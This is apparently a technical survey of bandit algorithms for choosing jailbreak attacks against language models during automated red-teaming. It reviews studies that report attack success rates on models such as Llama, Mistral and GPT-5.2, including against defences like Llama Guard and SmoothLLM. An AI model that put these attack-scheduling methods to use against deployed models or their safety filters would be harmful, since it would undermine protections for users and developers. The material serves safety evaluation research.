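Both attacks in the first pair start from harmless prompts, one about coding and the other about security. Their success rates differed by 28 points on Llama, 22 on Claude and 33 on Nova Pro. The security version succeeded more often on Llama and Claude but less often on Nova Pro, so a fixed correction would not work. With a typical error of 28 points, a link between them would be only about as informative as three direct probes.

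The second pair is two coding attacks that share a framework. Their success rates were within 2 points of each other on Llama and Nova Pro, but most of the other attacks also did about equally well on those models. In the competition, the team faced five models with specialised defences and used both coding attacks often enough to compare them on four. Their success rates differed by 3 to 37 points on those four models, and the attack that did better on three of them did worse on the fourth. A team that had concluded from Llama and Nova Pro that the two attacks were interchangeable could have chosen the much weaker one.

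*Red-Bandit* reports how often each rule chose each style and treats these shares as a guide to the target's weaknesses. But the two rules can produce different shares for the same model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, UCB used one style for 35% of its attempts, while epsilon-greedy used a different one for 71%. A style may have a large share only because it succeeded early, so the shares cannot show whether similar styles have similar success rates.

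Wen and colleagues divide their attacks into three families by mechanism, with six, three and seven members, but their planner does not use these families. On HarmBench, an average of 10.8 of the 16 attacks per target succeeded on at least one request where all the others failed. Attacks can therefore have different outcomes on the same request, but their average success rates could still be related. The records cover every attack on 920 requests and eight targets. Comparing success rates within and between families could show whether related attacks tend to do well on the same targets, but the researchers used the records to measure coverage instead.

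## Seventy attacks with one outcome or all outcomes revealed

A team that has run every attack on every request can replay its records to measure how much a learning algorithm improves when it receives more outcomes. Shukla and colleagues did this with 70 attacks, 15 open-weight models and about 11,000 harmful requests. They compared algorithms that receive one outcome per request with an algorithm that receives all 70. This comparison is the closest available measurement of how much shared information helps a red team.

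Each algorithm learned on 9,036 exploration requests. The researchers then froze what it had learned and had it choose one attack for each of 1,239 test requests. They calculated its success rate from the test requests alone, so failures during exploration did not lower it. Regret over a whole campaign would include those failures.

The target models used greedy decoding, which means they always chose the most probable next word, so the same attack on the same request always had the same outcome. This does not make learning easier for an algorithm that sees one outcome per request and never repeats a request, because the outcome of an attack that succeeds 60% of the time has the same variance whether the randomness comes from the choice of request or from the model's response. But success rates could differ on a deployed model that samples its words, and we cannot tell from the records how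 often a second attempt with the same attack would succeed.

### Weighted majority and EXP3

The algorithm that receives all outcomes is randomised weighted majority, also known as Hedge. It starts with equal weights on all attacks and chooses among them at random, in proportion to their weights. After each request, it cuts the weight of every attack that failed, here by about 3%. Over 9,036 requests, an attack with a success rate 1 point below the best attack's fails about 90 more times and ends with 6% of the best attack's weight, while an attack 10 points below ends with almost none.

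EXP3 adapts this idea to a learner that sees only the outcome of the attack it chose. Slivkins's textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), presents EXP3 as a reduction to the problem in which the learner sees every attack's outcome. EXP3 fills in the missing outcomes with estimates, dividing each observed success by the probability of having chosen that attack. A success counts as 70 if the attack had a 1 in 70 chance of being chosen, and as 2 if it had a 1 in 2 chance. This weighting makes the estimates right on average but very noisy.

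Both algorithms have guarantees that hold for any sequence of outcomes, even if the outcomes of different attacks on one request are correlated. With the best learning rate, weighted majority gets at most √(T ln K / 2) fewer successes than the best single attack, in the version of the bound given by *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026). For EXP3, the bound in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), is √(2TK ln K). With K = 70 attacks and T = 9,036 requests, the bounds are 138 and 2,318 lost successes, or 1.5% and 26% of the requests.

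### What the other 69 outcomes added

The averages below come from a version of the experiment that also tested whether learning carries over between domains. The requests covered six domains, including finance and healthcare, and each algorithm learned on five and chose attacks for the sixth. Its average stayed within about 6 points of its result when it learned on all six.

| Algorithm | Outcomes seen per request | Uses the request's text | Average success rate |
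|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority | 70 | No | 86.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | No | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | 1 | No | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | 1 | Yes | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | 1 | Yes | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | 1 | Yes | 47.2% |

Thompson sampling scored 1.6 points below weighted majority overall. It was behind in all six domains, by 0.8 to 2.7 points, so the difference is probably real, but it is small, at about 20 successes on 1,239 test requests. To gain those successes, a team that explores on all 9,036 requests would have to send each target 632,520 queries instead of 9,036.

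Choosing attacks at random would have succeeded about 47% of the time. This figure follows from the main experiment, where Shukla and colleagues report that Thompson sampling beat random choice by 37 points and EXP3 beat it by 27. Thompson sampling therefore achieved roughly 95% of weighted majority's improvement over random choice, with a seventieth of the queries.

No real feedback graph would let one probe reveal the outcomes of all 70 attacks, so weighted majority's result is an upper bound. After this much exploration, links between attacks could have raised Thompson sampling's average by at most about 1.6 points, and the gain would have been smaller in a library with several unrelated families of attacks.

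A single model, Gemma 3 27B, judged all the responses, and it agreed with the reference labels only about 94% of the time. Both algorithms used the same scores, so the judge's errors don't necessarily favour either, but the true difference could be somewhat larger or smaller than 1.6 points. That figure is also an average over 15 very different targets, with the average attack succeeding 75% of the time on the most vulnerable model and 9% on the most resistant. When most attacks work, a learner does well with almost any choice, so the extra outcomes may have helped much more on some targets than on others.

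The 13-point gap between EXP3 and weighted majority is a poor measure of how much the missing outcomes would help, because Thompson sampling did better than EXP3 without them. EXP3 did worse mainly because it adjusts its weights slowly, to guard against a misleading order of outcomes. With this experiment's settings, an attack 10 points behind the leader would typically still have about a sixth of the leader's weight after 9,036 requests.

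EXP3 also makes a fixed share of its choices at random, and it continued to do so on the test requests. The paper's formula for this share, as printed, omits the number of requests and would make every choice random. With that number restored, the share is 14%, which alone would lower EXP3's result by about 5 points. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that later work showed EXP3's basic guarantee holds without these random choices.

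Thompson sampling assumes that each attack has a fixed success rate, which fits requests in random order well. A red team that controls the order of its requests can randomize it, and so has little reason to use EXP3, which explores more to guard against changing success rates.

### Algorithms that use the text

LinUCB, SquareCB and LinearCB are contextual bandit algorithms. They convert the text of the request, with the attack applied, into a short list of numbers and use it to predict the chance of success. In principle they could beat weighted majority, which looks for the single best attack for each target. All three did worse than EXP3, and LinearCB did no better than random choice. The researchers are not entirely sure why, but suggest that the choice of text features and prediction method may be responsible.

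LinearCB and SquareCB also share information between attacks. Each fits one prediction model to all 70, so a success with one attack raises the predictions for others whose text the model represents similarly. LinUCB fits a separate model for each attack and did better than both. The algorithms also explore in different ways, so this result doesn't by itself show that sharing information through text is harmful.

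SquareCB's settings account for much of its low score. Apart from the attack with the highest predicted success rate, it chooses each attack with probability 1/(70 + 58d), where d is how far that attack's predicted success rate falls below the highest. Even if the other 69 attacks were all 100 percentage points below, they would together get 54% of the choices. At a more realistic 40 points below, they would get 74%. SquareCB kept this rule during the test, so it would have scored poorly even with accurate predictions.

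The same explanation fits LinearCB less well, because its rule lets it choose the attack with the highest predicted success rate up to 70% of the time. It did no better than random choice, so it must have predicted similar success rates for most attacks or the highest rates for poor ones. LinearCB and LinUCB were also still improving when exploration ended. When the researchers let them continue learning on the test requests, their average success rates rose by 5 and 6 points, respectively.

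### When probes are scarce

A learner that spreads the 9,036 exploration requests evenly tests each attack about 129 times. An average of 129 yes-or-no outcomes has a standard error of at most 4.4 percentage points, and Thompson sampling estimates the leading attacks more precisely than that because it tries them more often. Seeing the other attacks' outcomes therefore adds little.

Shukla and colleagues also removed the exploration phase, so each algorithm had to learn on the 1,239 test requests while it was being scored. Weighted majority did about as well as before, but success rates fell sharply for the algorithms that receive only one outcome per request, which now averaged only about 18 probes per attack. Weighted majority receives that many outcomes for every attack after 18 requests and can use what it has learned on the other 1,221.

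Performance fell both because the learners had less information and because the failures they learned from now counted against them. This experiment does not separate the two causes. A red team would face both problems if it had no set of exploration requests that were exempt from scoring.

Links between attacks should therefore matter most when there are few probes per attack. The minimax theory predicts the same pattern. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss per request is √(α/T), where α is the independence number. The 9,036 requests are far fewer than the 233,000 probes at which Wu and colleagues' bound for 70 unrelated attacks starts to apply, so these figures only show how the loss changes:

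| Requests | 70 unrelated attacks | Seven families of ten | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,239 | 24 points | 7.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 9,036 | 8.8 points | 2.8 points | 1.1 points |

The seven families reduce the loss by about 16 points in the shorter campaign and 6 in the longer one. Thompson sampling's measured disadvantage of 1.6 points is much smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the first and last columns at 9,036 requests. The formula describes the worst possible success rates and includes losses during exploration, which the experiment left out.

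The researchers' curves for different exploration lengths are consistent with this prediction. On Llama 3.1 8B, every algorithm's success rate increased with longer exploration, whether or not learning continued during the test. Weighted majority had little room to improve because it did almost as well without any exploration. The others had much more room, so the gap must have narrowed as exploration increased. No experiment gave the learners an intermediate graph such as the seven families, so only theory predicts how quickly partial links would close the gap.

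### Paying for more outcomes

A team without reliable links between attacks can still see more outcomes by running several attacks on each request. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) analyses a learner that sees M of N outcomes in each round. Its regret over T rounds grows as √((N/M)T), up to logarithmic factors. Running 10 of the 70 attacks on each request, rather than one, would therefore reduce regret by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

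It would also take ten times as many queries. With a fixed total of Q queries, the team can cover Q/M requests, and the average loss per request becomes √(N/Q), which does not depend on M. With about 9,000 queries and 70 attacks, the loss is about 8.8 points whether the team runs one attack on each of 9,036 requests or all 70 on each of 129.

Using extra queries to see more outcomes per request therefore makes sense if suitable requests are harder to obtain than queries. Unlike a true side observation, it does not make a limited number of queries more informative.

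### A trial misled by the order of requests

A simple alternative to a bandit algorithm is to run all 70 attacks on the first 129 requests and keep the most successful one. This uses about as many queries as running one attack on each of the 9,036 exploration requests. Shukla and colleagues object that the first requests may be unrepresentative, and they constructed an order that exploits this. On Llama 3.1 70B, the attack selected in the short trial succeeded on only 5.1% of the test requests. Thompson sampling, which learned from the full exploration set in the same order, achieved 67.2%.

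Such an order is easy to construct, because an attack that succeeds 5.1% of the time would succeed on about 460 of the 9,036 requests, more than enough to fill the first 129 places. But it is almost impossible to get by chance. If two attacks have success rates of 5% and 67%, the difference between their observed rates in a random sample of 129 requests has a standard error of about 4.6 points. That difference would have to fall more than 13 standard errors below its expected value for the two attacks to tie.

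A team can remove this risk by shuffling its requests before the trial, or by deciding at random, as each request arrives, whether to run all the attacks on it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a similar setting, in which a learner may ask to see every outcome in only a limited number of rounds. Choosing those rounds at random gives a near-optimal guarantee, even if an adversary fixed the order in advance. If each request had a 1 in 70 chance of being chosen, the team would run all the attacks on about 129 requests spread throughout the campaign.

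The constructed example also makes Thompson sampling look more robust than the theory supports. The researchers point out that bandit algorithms can have guarantees that hold for any order of outcomes, but EXP3 has such a guarantee and Thompson sampling does not. They designed their order to make the short trial misleading, and Thompson sampling had thousands of later requests to correct its early estimates.

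UCB can fail badly on an order of requests designed against it. With two attacks, anyone who knows the rule can predict which one UCB will choose for each request and arrange the outcomes so that the chosen attack fails and the other succeeds. UCB then never succeeds, although at least one of the attacks would have succeeded on half or more of the requests.

A red team is more likely to encounter an accidental order, such as that of a benchmark sorted by subject. The cross-domain results suggest such an order would do limited damage here, because what the algorithms learned on five domains worked almost as well on the sixth. Shuffling cannot help if the target changes during the campaign, for example because its developer adds a filter.

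### Choices learned on another model

A team with limited access to its target could explore on another model and use the learned choices on the target. Shukla and colleagues tested this with EXP3. For Gemma 3 27B as the target, the results were close to those of learning on the target itself:

| Model used for exploration | Success rate on Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% |
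| Gemma 3 12B | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82% |

The choices learned on Llama 3.3 70B also achieved 83% to 91% on four smaller models from two other developers. Such transfer requires no exploration on the target model, so it can save more probes than using links between attacks does.

But success rates on other models can be misleading for a resistant target. The attack with the highest average success rate across the 15 models, 73%, succeeded only 6% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Thompson sampling, which learned from results on gpt-oss-20b itself, reached 49%. The attacks that worked best on the two gpt-oss models were different from those that worked best on the other models.

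A low average can also be misleading. When the researchers removed the 60 attacks with the highest averages, weighted majority, EXP3 and LinUCB still succeeded about half the time using the remaining ten, while random choice succeeded about 20% of the time. An attack that does poorly on most models can still be effective against a particular one, so a team that discards attacks with low averages may lose its best option.

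The researchers also tried attack choices learned on Llama 3.1 8B against Grok, a commercial model, and succeeded 21% of the time. The success rate varied considerably with Grok's settings and the time of day. They did not run a full exploration phase on Grok, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from poor transfer and how much from stronger defences.

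## Adaptive Instruction Composition: links between attacks inferred from text

Links between attacks should help most when probes are scarce, as they are in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. The system, developed by Jesse Zymet and colleagues at the bank Capital One, has a library of 13,311 attack tactics but only 10,000 probes, too few to try every tactic even once. It uses the text of each tactic and request to predict which untried combinations will succeed.

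### Observing and inferring

A learner can add a side observation to another attack's average without knowing how the two attacks relate. But to estimate A3's success rate from A1's results, it needs a model of how the two rates vary together.

Suppose that before any tests, the team expects each attack to succeed 30% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance is then v = 0.0225. The team also believes that the success rates of A1 and A3 have a correlation of 0.8, which makes their covariance c = 0.018. It probes A1 100 times and gets 50 successes, an average with a noise variance of s = 0.25/100 = 0.0025. If the beliefs and the noise are Gaussian, the new estimate for A3 and its variance are

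0.30 + c/(v + s) × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.44 and

v − c²/(v + s) = 0.0095.

The standard deviation falls from 0.15 to 0.098, as much as it would after about 15 direct probes of A3. Even unlimited probes of A1 would reduce it only as much as about 20 direct probes of A3, while 100 true side observations would reduce it as much as 100 direct probes. The estimate of 0.44 is above A3's true rate of 0.30, but the learner still treats the estimate as uncertain, and direct probes of A3 would gradually correct it.

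The correlation of 0.8 has to come from somewhere. Six attacks form 15 pairs, and 13,311 tactics form nearly 89 million, so a team needs a rule that derives every correlation from a description of the attacks. There are several ways to do this:

- A kernel is a formula that calculates the covariance of two attacks, usually from the distance between their descriptions.
- A feature model gives each attack a few numerical attributes and learns a weight for each attribute, so a probe of one attack changes the predictions for others with similar attributes.
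- A neural network learns its own features from the descriptions.

All of these assume that attacks with similar descriptions have similar success rates.

### Where red teams get real side observations

A team can get some extra outcomes without another query. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) scored GPT-3's responses for toxicity in one experiment and for profanity in another. A team could score every response for both. Similarly, a judge's score from 0 to 1 shows whether the response would count as a success under any threshold. These observations are exact, but they describe the same attack under another measure of harm, so they don't help a team choose between A1 and A3.

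Logical relations between outcomes can help with that choice. In the earlier example where A3 fails whenever A1 fails, a team that only wants the best attack can drop A3 without testing it. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Correlated Arms* (Gupta, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019) analyses a weaker form of this knowledge, in which the learner is given an upper limit on one arm's expected payoff for each outcome of another arm.

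For example, suppose A3 succeeds on at most 10% of the requests where A1 fails and at most 60% of those where A1 succeeds. A1 succeeds half the time, so A3's success rate is at most 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.35. This is below A1's rate of 0.5, so probing A1 is enough to show that A3 is not the best attack. Gupta and colleagues' C-UCB algorithm applies the ordinary UCB rule only to arms that it cannot exclude in this way. It plays each excludable arm no more than a constant number of times, while its plays of other inferior arms grow as ln T. If the team has no information about a pair of attacks, it can set the limit to 1, and the algorithm treats that pair as an ordinary bandit would.

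A team could estimate these limits from records such as those of Shukla and colleagues, which cover every attack on the same requests. The limits might not hold for a new target, and a limit that is too low could exclude the best attack.

Gupta and colleagues also distinguish correlated outcomes from related success rates. Two attacks could each succeed half the time but on entirely different requests. A model of success rates would correctly give them similar estimates, even though one would fail on every request where the other succeeded. Text-based methods usually model success rates.

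### A Gaussian process over prompts

Lee and colleagues built an early red-teaming system that infers success from text. Each option is a complete prompt from a pool of up to a million, and the system never tests the same one twice. A classifier scores the target's response from −1 to 1, and scores above 0 count as successes.

The system uses a Gaussian process, which extends the calculation for A1 and A3 to any number of options. A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which texts with similar meanings tend to be close together. The covariance of two prompts with embeddings x and x′ is

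k(x, x′) = a² exp(−Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|^ν / βᵢ).

It is largest for identical embeddings and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. The system fits a² and the βᵢ to past results. A large βᵢ means that differences in dimension i have little effect.

After testing a random sample, the system predicts a mean and variance for every untested prompt. It then tests those with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a prompt would exceed a reference score, counting any shortfall as zero. The score includes a penalty for resembling earlier successes. Exact calculations take time proportional to the cube of the number of results, so the system fits the model to a subset of them.

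The table gives the share of 20,000 queries that succeeded against BlenderBot, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters. Language models wrote the first two pools, and the others come from dialogue datasets.

| Pool | Random | Gaussian process | Most offensive prompts first | Gaussian process with offensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| OPT-66B | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
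| ConvAI2 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

The Gaussian process found 2 to 13 times as many successes as random choice. On ConvAI2, even a perfect method could not have done much better. Only about 1,300 of the pool's 116,000 prompts (1.1%) succeed, and the Gaussian process found about 860 of them.

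Much of what the Gaussian process learned was simple, however. On three of the five pools, it did worse than a rule that tests the prompts a classifier rates most offensive and does not use the target's responses. When the Gaussian process also received the offensiveness scores, it beat the rule by 11 points on one pool and 5 on another, but by less than 1 on the other three. Text predicted success here partly because offensive prompts draw offensive replies, so these results provide little evidence about whether related jailbreaks succeed together.

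### Choosing among 672 million combinations

Zymet and colleagues combine tactics with harmful requests, both collected from the internet. Their library has 50,500 requests, and there are over 8 trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics. The main experiments use one tactic at a time, which leaves about 672 million combinations.

The system converts each request and each tactic into an embedding of 768 numbers and then compresses this to 10. A combination is therefore a list of 20 numbers, x. A small neural network with 2,201 adjustable weights, θ, turns x into a predicted success rate f(x). Each round goes as follows:

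1. The system draws 500 combinations at random.
2. For each one, it calculates a mean, μ = f(x), and a variance, σ² = λ Σⱼ gⱼ(x)²/Uⱼ. Here gⱼ(x) is the rate at which the prediction changes with weight j, and Uⱼ records how much past probes have revealed about that weight. Every Uⱼ starts at λ, a setting that controls exploration.
3. It draws a score for each combination from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance, and picks the combination with the highest score. This is Thompson sampling with a network in place of separate averages.
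4. An attacker model writes a prompt from the chosen combination, the target responds, and a judge returns r = 1 for a harmful response or 0 otherwise.
5. The system adds gⱼ(x)² to each Uⱼ and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − rᵢ)² + (λ/2t) ‖θ − θ₀‖². The first term measures how badly the network fits the outcomes so far, and the second, which fades with the number of rounds t, keeps the weights near their starting values θ₀.

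The links between combinations come from the shared weights. If the network adjusts its weights after a probe of x, its prediction for another combination x′ changes by approximately

η (r − f(x)) Σⱼ gⱼ(x) gⱼ(x′),

where η is the learning rate, here 0.01. This ignores earlier outcomes, which the same adjustment also has to fit. The sum measures how much the two predictions depend on the same weights, so it does the job of a kernel. Suppose the network predicted a 20% chance for x and the probe succeeded. If the sum is 10, the prediction for x′ rises by 0.01 × 0.80 × 10 = 0.08. If it is 1, the prediction rises by only 0.008.

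A probe of x also reduces the network's uncertainty about x′. If past probes have added Gⱼ to Uⱼ, roughly λ/(λ + Gⱼ) of weight j's original contribution to the variance remains. With Gⱼ = 1, this is 50% for λ = 1 but 1% for λ = 0.01. The choice of λ does not affect the initial variance, but it determines how quickly the draws settle around the network's predictions.

The system never reuses a combination that has succeeded, so the learner has to keep finding new ones that work. Regret relative to the best single attack is therefore the wrong measure.

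### Results over 10,000 probes

Zymet and colleagues compared random choice with a cautious setting (λ = 1) and an aggressive one (λ = 0.1 for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for the two Llama models):

| Target | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The standard error of each rate is at most 0.5 points, so chance outcomes of individual probes cannot explain the differences. These averages include the early rounds, when the network had learned little. With λ = 0.01, the success rate on Mistral-7B reached about 78% by the end. A version that used UCB instead of Thompson sampling reached about 75%, so the choice rule seems to matter less than the amount of exploration.

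The aggressive setting got many of its successes by reusing requests. The number of distinct requests among the successes was highest under the cautious setting on every target:

| Target | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Llama-3-70B | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |

On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive setting had about five times as many successes as random choice but covered only 22% more requests. Its successful requests were also more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.15 for the other two methods. Embeddings that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1. On Mistral-7B, the similarity rose from 0.15 among the first 500 successes to 0.33 among the last.

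Using three tactics at once spread the successes over more requests, with 5,414 successes across 3,663 distinct requests on Mistral-7B. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses text similarity more directly to diversify attacks, by rewarding an attacker for prompts unlike its earlier ones.

The network also worked on targets it was not trained on. After training on Llama-3-70B under the aggressive setting, a frozen network succeeded in 55.5% of 5,000 probes of Mistral-7B. When trained on Mistral-7B and tested on Llama-3-70B, it succeeded in 25.4%, well below the 45.0% for learning on Llama-3-70B itself but almost three times the rate for random choice.

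A team might be able to predict when such transfer will work. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 requests on 20 open-weight models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless prompts. For highly similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models. Measuring similarity requires access to both models' internal states, but no attacks on the target.

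### Links between tactics or between requests

In the other red-teaming experiments so far, the learner received a request and chose an attack for it. Here the learner also chooses the request, so it can succeed more often by picking requests that the target readily answers, even if its tactics don't improve.

It could do this even without using similarity. Each request appears among the 500 candidates in about 99 of the 10,000 rounds, so a learner can return to a request that worked and combine it with a different tactic. On Llama-3-70B under the aggressive setting, requests that succeeded at least once succeeded 4.3 times on average.

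The cautious setting is better evidence that text carries information. Its 1,552 successes on Llama-3-70B used 1,321 distinct requests and 1,414 distinct tactics. After removing every success that reused a request or tactic from an earlier success, at least 1,183 remain, 35% more than random choice achieved in total. Most of these must come from generalising to new texts.

An experiment with different embeddings also suggests that meaning matters. Zymet and colleagues compared BERT, a general language model, with SBERT, a version trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. On Mistral-7B, the network learned faster and reached a higher success rate with SBERT. Compressing each text to 10 numbers also worked better than compressing it to 50, probably because a shorter description makes the network apply more of what it learns from one text to others.

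None of this shows that similar tactics succeed together, because the network may have learned mainly about requests. Zymet and colleagues found that the aggressive setting narrowed the range of requests but not of tactics, with about 480 distinct tactics per 500 successes on Mistral-7B. They suggest that the targets guard against certain types of request rather than tactic. But 480 distinct tactics could be variations on a few ideas, and the paper does not report how similar the successful tactics were. Researchers could test this directly by shuffling the embeddings among the tactics and leaving those of the requests intact. If the success rate fell, links between tactics must have been helping.

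The researchers also tested the network on 400 fixed requests from HarmBench, where it could choose only the tactic. With up to 150 attempts per request, it succeeded on all the requests against Mistral-7B and 93.4% of them against Llama-3-70B. The best earlier method in the comparison succeeded on 97.6% and 67.2%, respectively. Independent attempts that each had a 1.8% chance of success would also reach 93.4% after 150 tries. The comparison does not include a random choice of tactics, so it cannot show how much the learned choices contributed.

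### Whether related attacks succeed together

Different attacks' success rates rise and fall together across targets because some models are easier to attack in general. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) compared models from six families and found a rank correlation of 0.94 between the success rate of plain harmful requests and that of a whole set of attacks. A few plain requests can therefore show roughly how vulnerable a target is. But if a weak target raises the success rates of A1 and A3 equally, this correlation doesn't indicate which attack is better.

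Experiments on models' internal activations also suggest that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied 25 types of jailbreak on four older models. For each effective type, they calculated a vector, the average change in the model's activations when the jailbreak is added to a request. They then took successful jailbreaks from all the effective types and ran them again while subtracting one type's vector from the activations. Whichever vector they subtracted, the average success rate fell from 100% to below 14% on every model, even though many of the jailbreaks had nothing in common in wording. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered it only to 57–71%.

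This suggests that a defence against one attack could weaken many others, lowering their success rates together. Related attacks can still have very different success rates. In the same experiments, two variants of one style-based attack succeeded on 84% and 26% of requests on the larger Vicuna model, but on 84% and 72% on the smaller one. Across the four models, the differences ranged from 13 to 57 points. Even if a team corrected for the average difference of 33 points, its estimate of one variant from the other would typically be off by about 20 points, making it about as accurate as an estimate from six direct probes.

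In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested whether the signs of success under some attacks also predict success under others. They applied 35 attacks to 300 requests and trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether a prompt would succeed. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For attacks in the training data, accuracy was above 80% on three models and about 70% or more on the other two.

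The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks, trained classifiers on nine of them, and tested them on the tenth. Accuracy was often below 50% and typically averaged less than 70%. Predictions were consistently better for one Mistral model, which had no safety training. Internal states contain more information about how a model processes a prompt than a text embedding does, so any method that infers success under a new kind of attack may also be inaccurate.

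The results of Kirch and colleagues and Ball and colleagues are compatible if attacks use different prompt features to disable refusals in a similar way. The classifiers also had a harder task than the network of Zymet and colleagues, because they had to make predictions for an entirely new method, whereas most of the 13,311 tactics probably have close relatives in the library. Inference from text is therefore more plausible between variants of a tactic than between families, although the two style-based variants show that even close relatives can differ greatly.

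Combinations of attacks are even harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the combinations their system reused on Llama-3.1-70B included attacks with low success rates on their own. A model that predicts a combination's success by adding up the effects of its parts would tend to miss these combinations. Zymet and colleagues' network can in principle learn interactions between parts, because it receives the embeddings of all the parts together.

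A language model can also infer links without an explicit formula. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the attacker works across ten tasks, carries lessons between attempts, and chooses which task to attack next. It might link two attacks that share a mechanism even if their wording differs. But without an explicit variance for each prediction, a team cannot calculate how many direct probes such a lesson could replace.

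## Thirty attacks with five attempts per request

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* compares a language model's judgement about attacks with past success rates and with feedback from the current campaign. The researchers used the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues had reproduced. They sent 100 harmful requests to each of three targets, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2, and repeated the GPT-5.2 tests with three defences. For each request, a policy puts the attacks in order, and the system tries them one at a time until one succeeds or five have failed.

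### Four ways to order the attacks

The researchers tested four policies:

- A fixed ranking uses each attack's success rate on 50 earlier requests and keeps the same order throughout.
- A language-model ranking gives GPT-4o those success rates, a description of the target and a description of each attack. GPT-4o then ranks all 30 attacks for each request.
- Thompson sampling starts from the past success rates and updates them with each outcome.
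- A combined policy adjusts the language model's ranking with the outcomes so far.

Under Thompson sampling, an attack with a past success rate of p starts with Beta parameters 5p + 1 and 5(1 − p) + 1. For a rate of 60%, these are 4 and 3. Before each request, the policy sorts the attacks by a random draw from each one's Beta distribution. After the request, it updates only the attacks it tried, adding 1 to the first parameter for each success and 1 to the second for each failure. On GPT-5.2, the policy made about 2.5 attempts per request, so 100 requests produced an average of only about eight outcomes per attack.

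The combined policy gives an attack 30 points if the language model ranks it first, 29 if second, and so on. It then adds ln((1 + successes)/(1 + failures)). Twenty failures without a success subtract 3.0 points, equivalent to about three places in the language model's ranking. An attack gets no adjustment if it is untried or has succeeded exactly half the time.

### Past success rates under a new defence

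The first defence, Backtranslation, infers the request behind a response and judges that request instead of the original prompt. The second, SmoothLLM, tests slightly altered copies of the prompt. The third uses the safety classifier Llama Guard to screen prompts and responses. Each cell below gives the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded against GPT-5.2 on the first attempt, then within five attempts.

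| Defence | Fixed ranking | Language model | Thompson sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44 / 79.8 |
| Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39 / 67 |
| SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55 |
| Llama Guard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14 / 34.6 |

Without a defence, the fixed ranking's Success@5 was within 3 points of the best policy's. With Llama Guard, the top-ranked attack dropped out of the top ten and the seventh-ranked attack became the best. Thompson sampling's Success@5 was 6.4 points above the fixed ranking's, but with only 100 requests, this lead could be due to chance. The combined policy's lead of 15.6 points is about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent.

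Thompson sampling can recover from a misleading history because it counts the 50 earlier requests as only five observations. An attack with a past success rate of 80% starts with an estimated mean of 0.71, which falls to 0.29 after ten failures in a row. If the policy counted all 50 requests in full, the same failures would lower the estimate only from 0.79 to 0.66.

This discount hurts performance when the history is still accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was an easy target, and the fixed ranking succeeded on the first attempt for 92% of requests, compared with 86.2% for Thompson sampling. If two attacks have past rates of 90% and 70%, Thompson sampling's initial draws put the weaker one ahead about a quarter of the time. With all 50 observations, this would happen less than 1% of the time. The gap disappeared by the fifth attempt, when both policies had succeeded on 99% of requests. On Gemma-4-26B,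 Thompson sampling trailed the fixed ranking by 9 points on the first attempt and 3 points over five.

A team could check whether its history still applies before deciding how much weight to give it. An attack that still succeeds 90% of the time has only a one in a thousand chance of failing three times in a row.

### Learning without past success rates

The researchers also removed the past success rates, which turned the fixed ranking into a random order. The cells again give success for one attempt and for up to five.

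| Target | Random order | Language model | Thompson sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 / 83 | 47 / 96 | 78 / 96 | 47 / 97 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18 / 74 | 34 / 82 | 47 / 80 | 50 / 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 / 19 | 20 / 55 | 40 / 64 | 32 / 61 |

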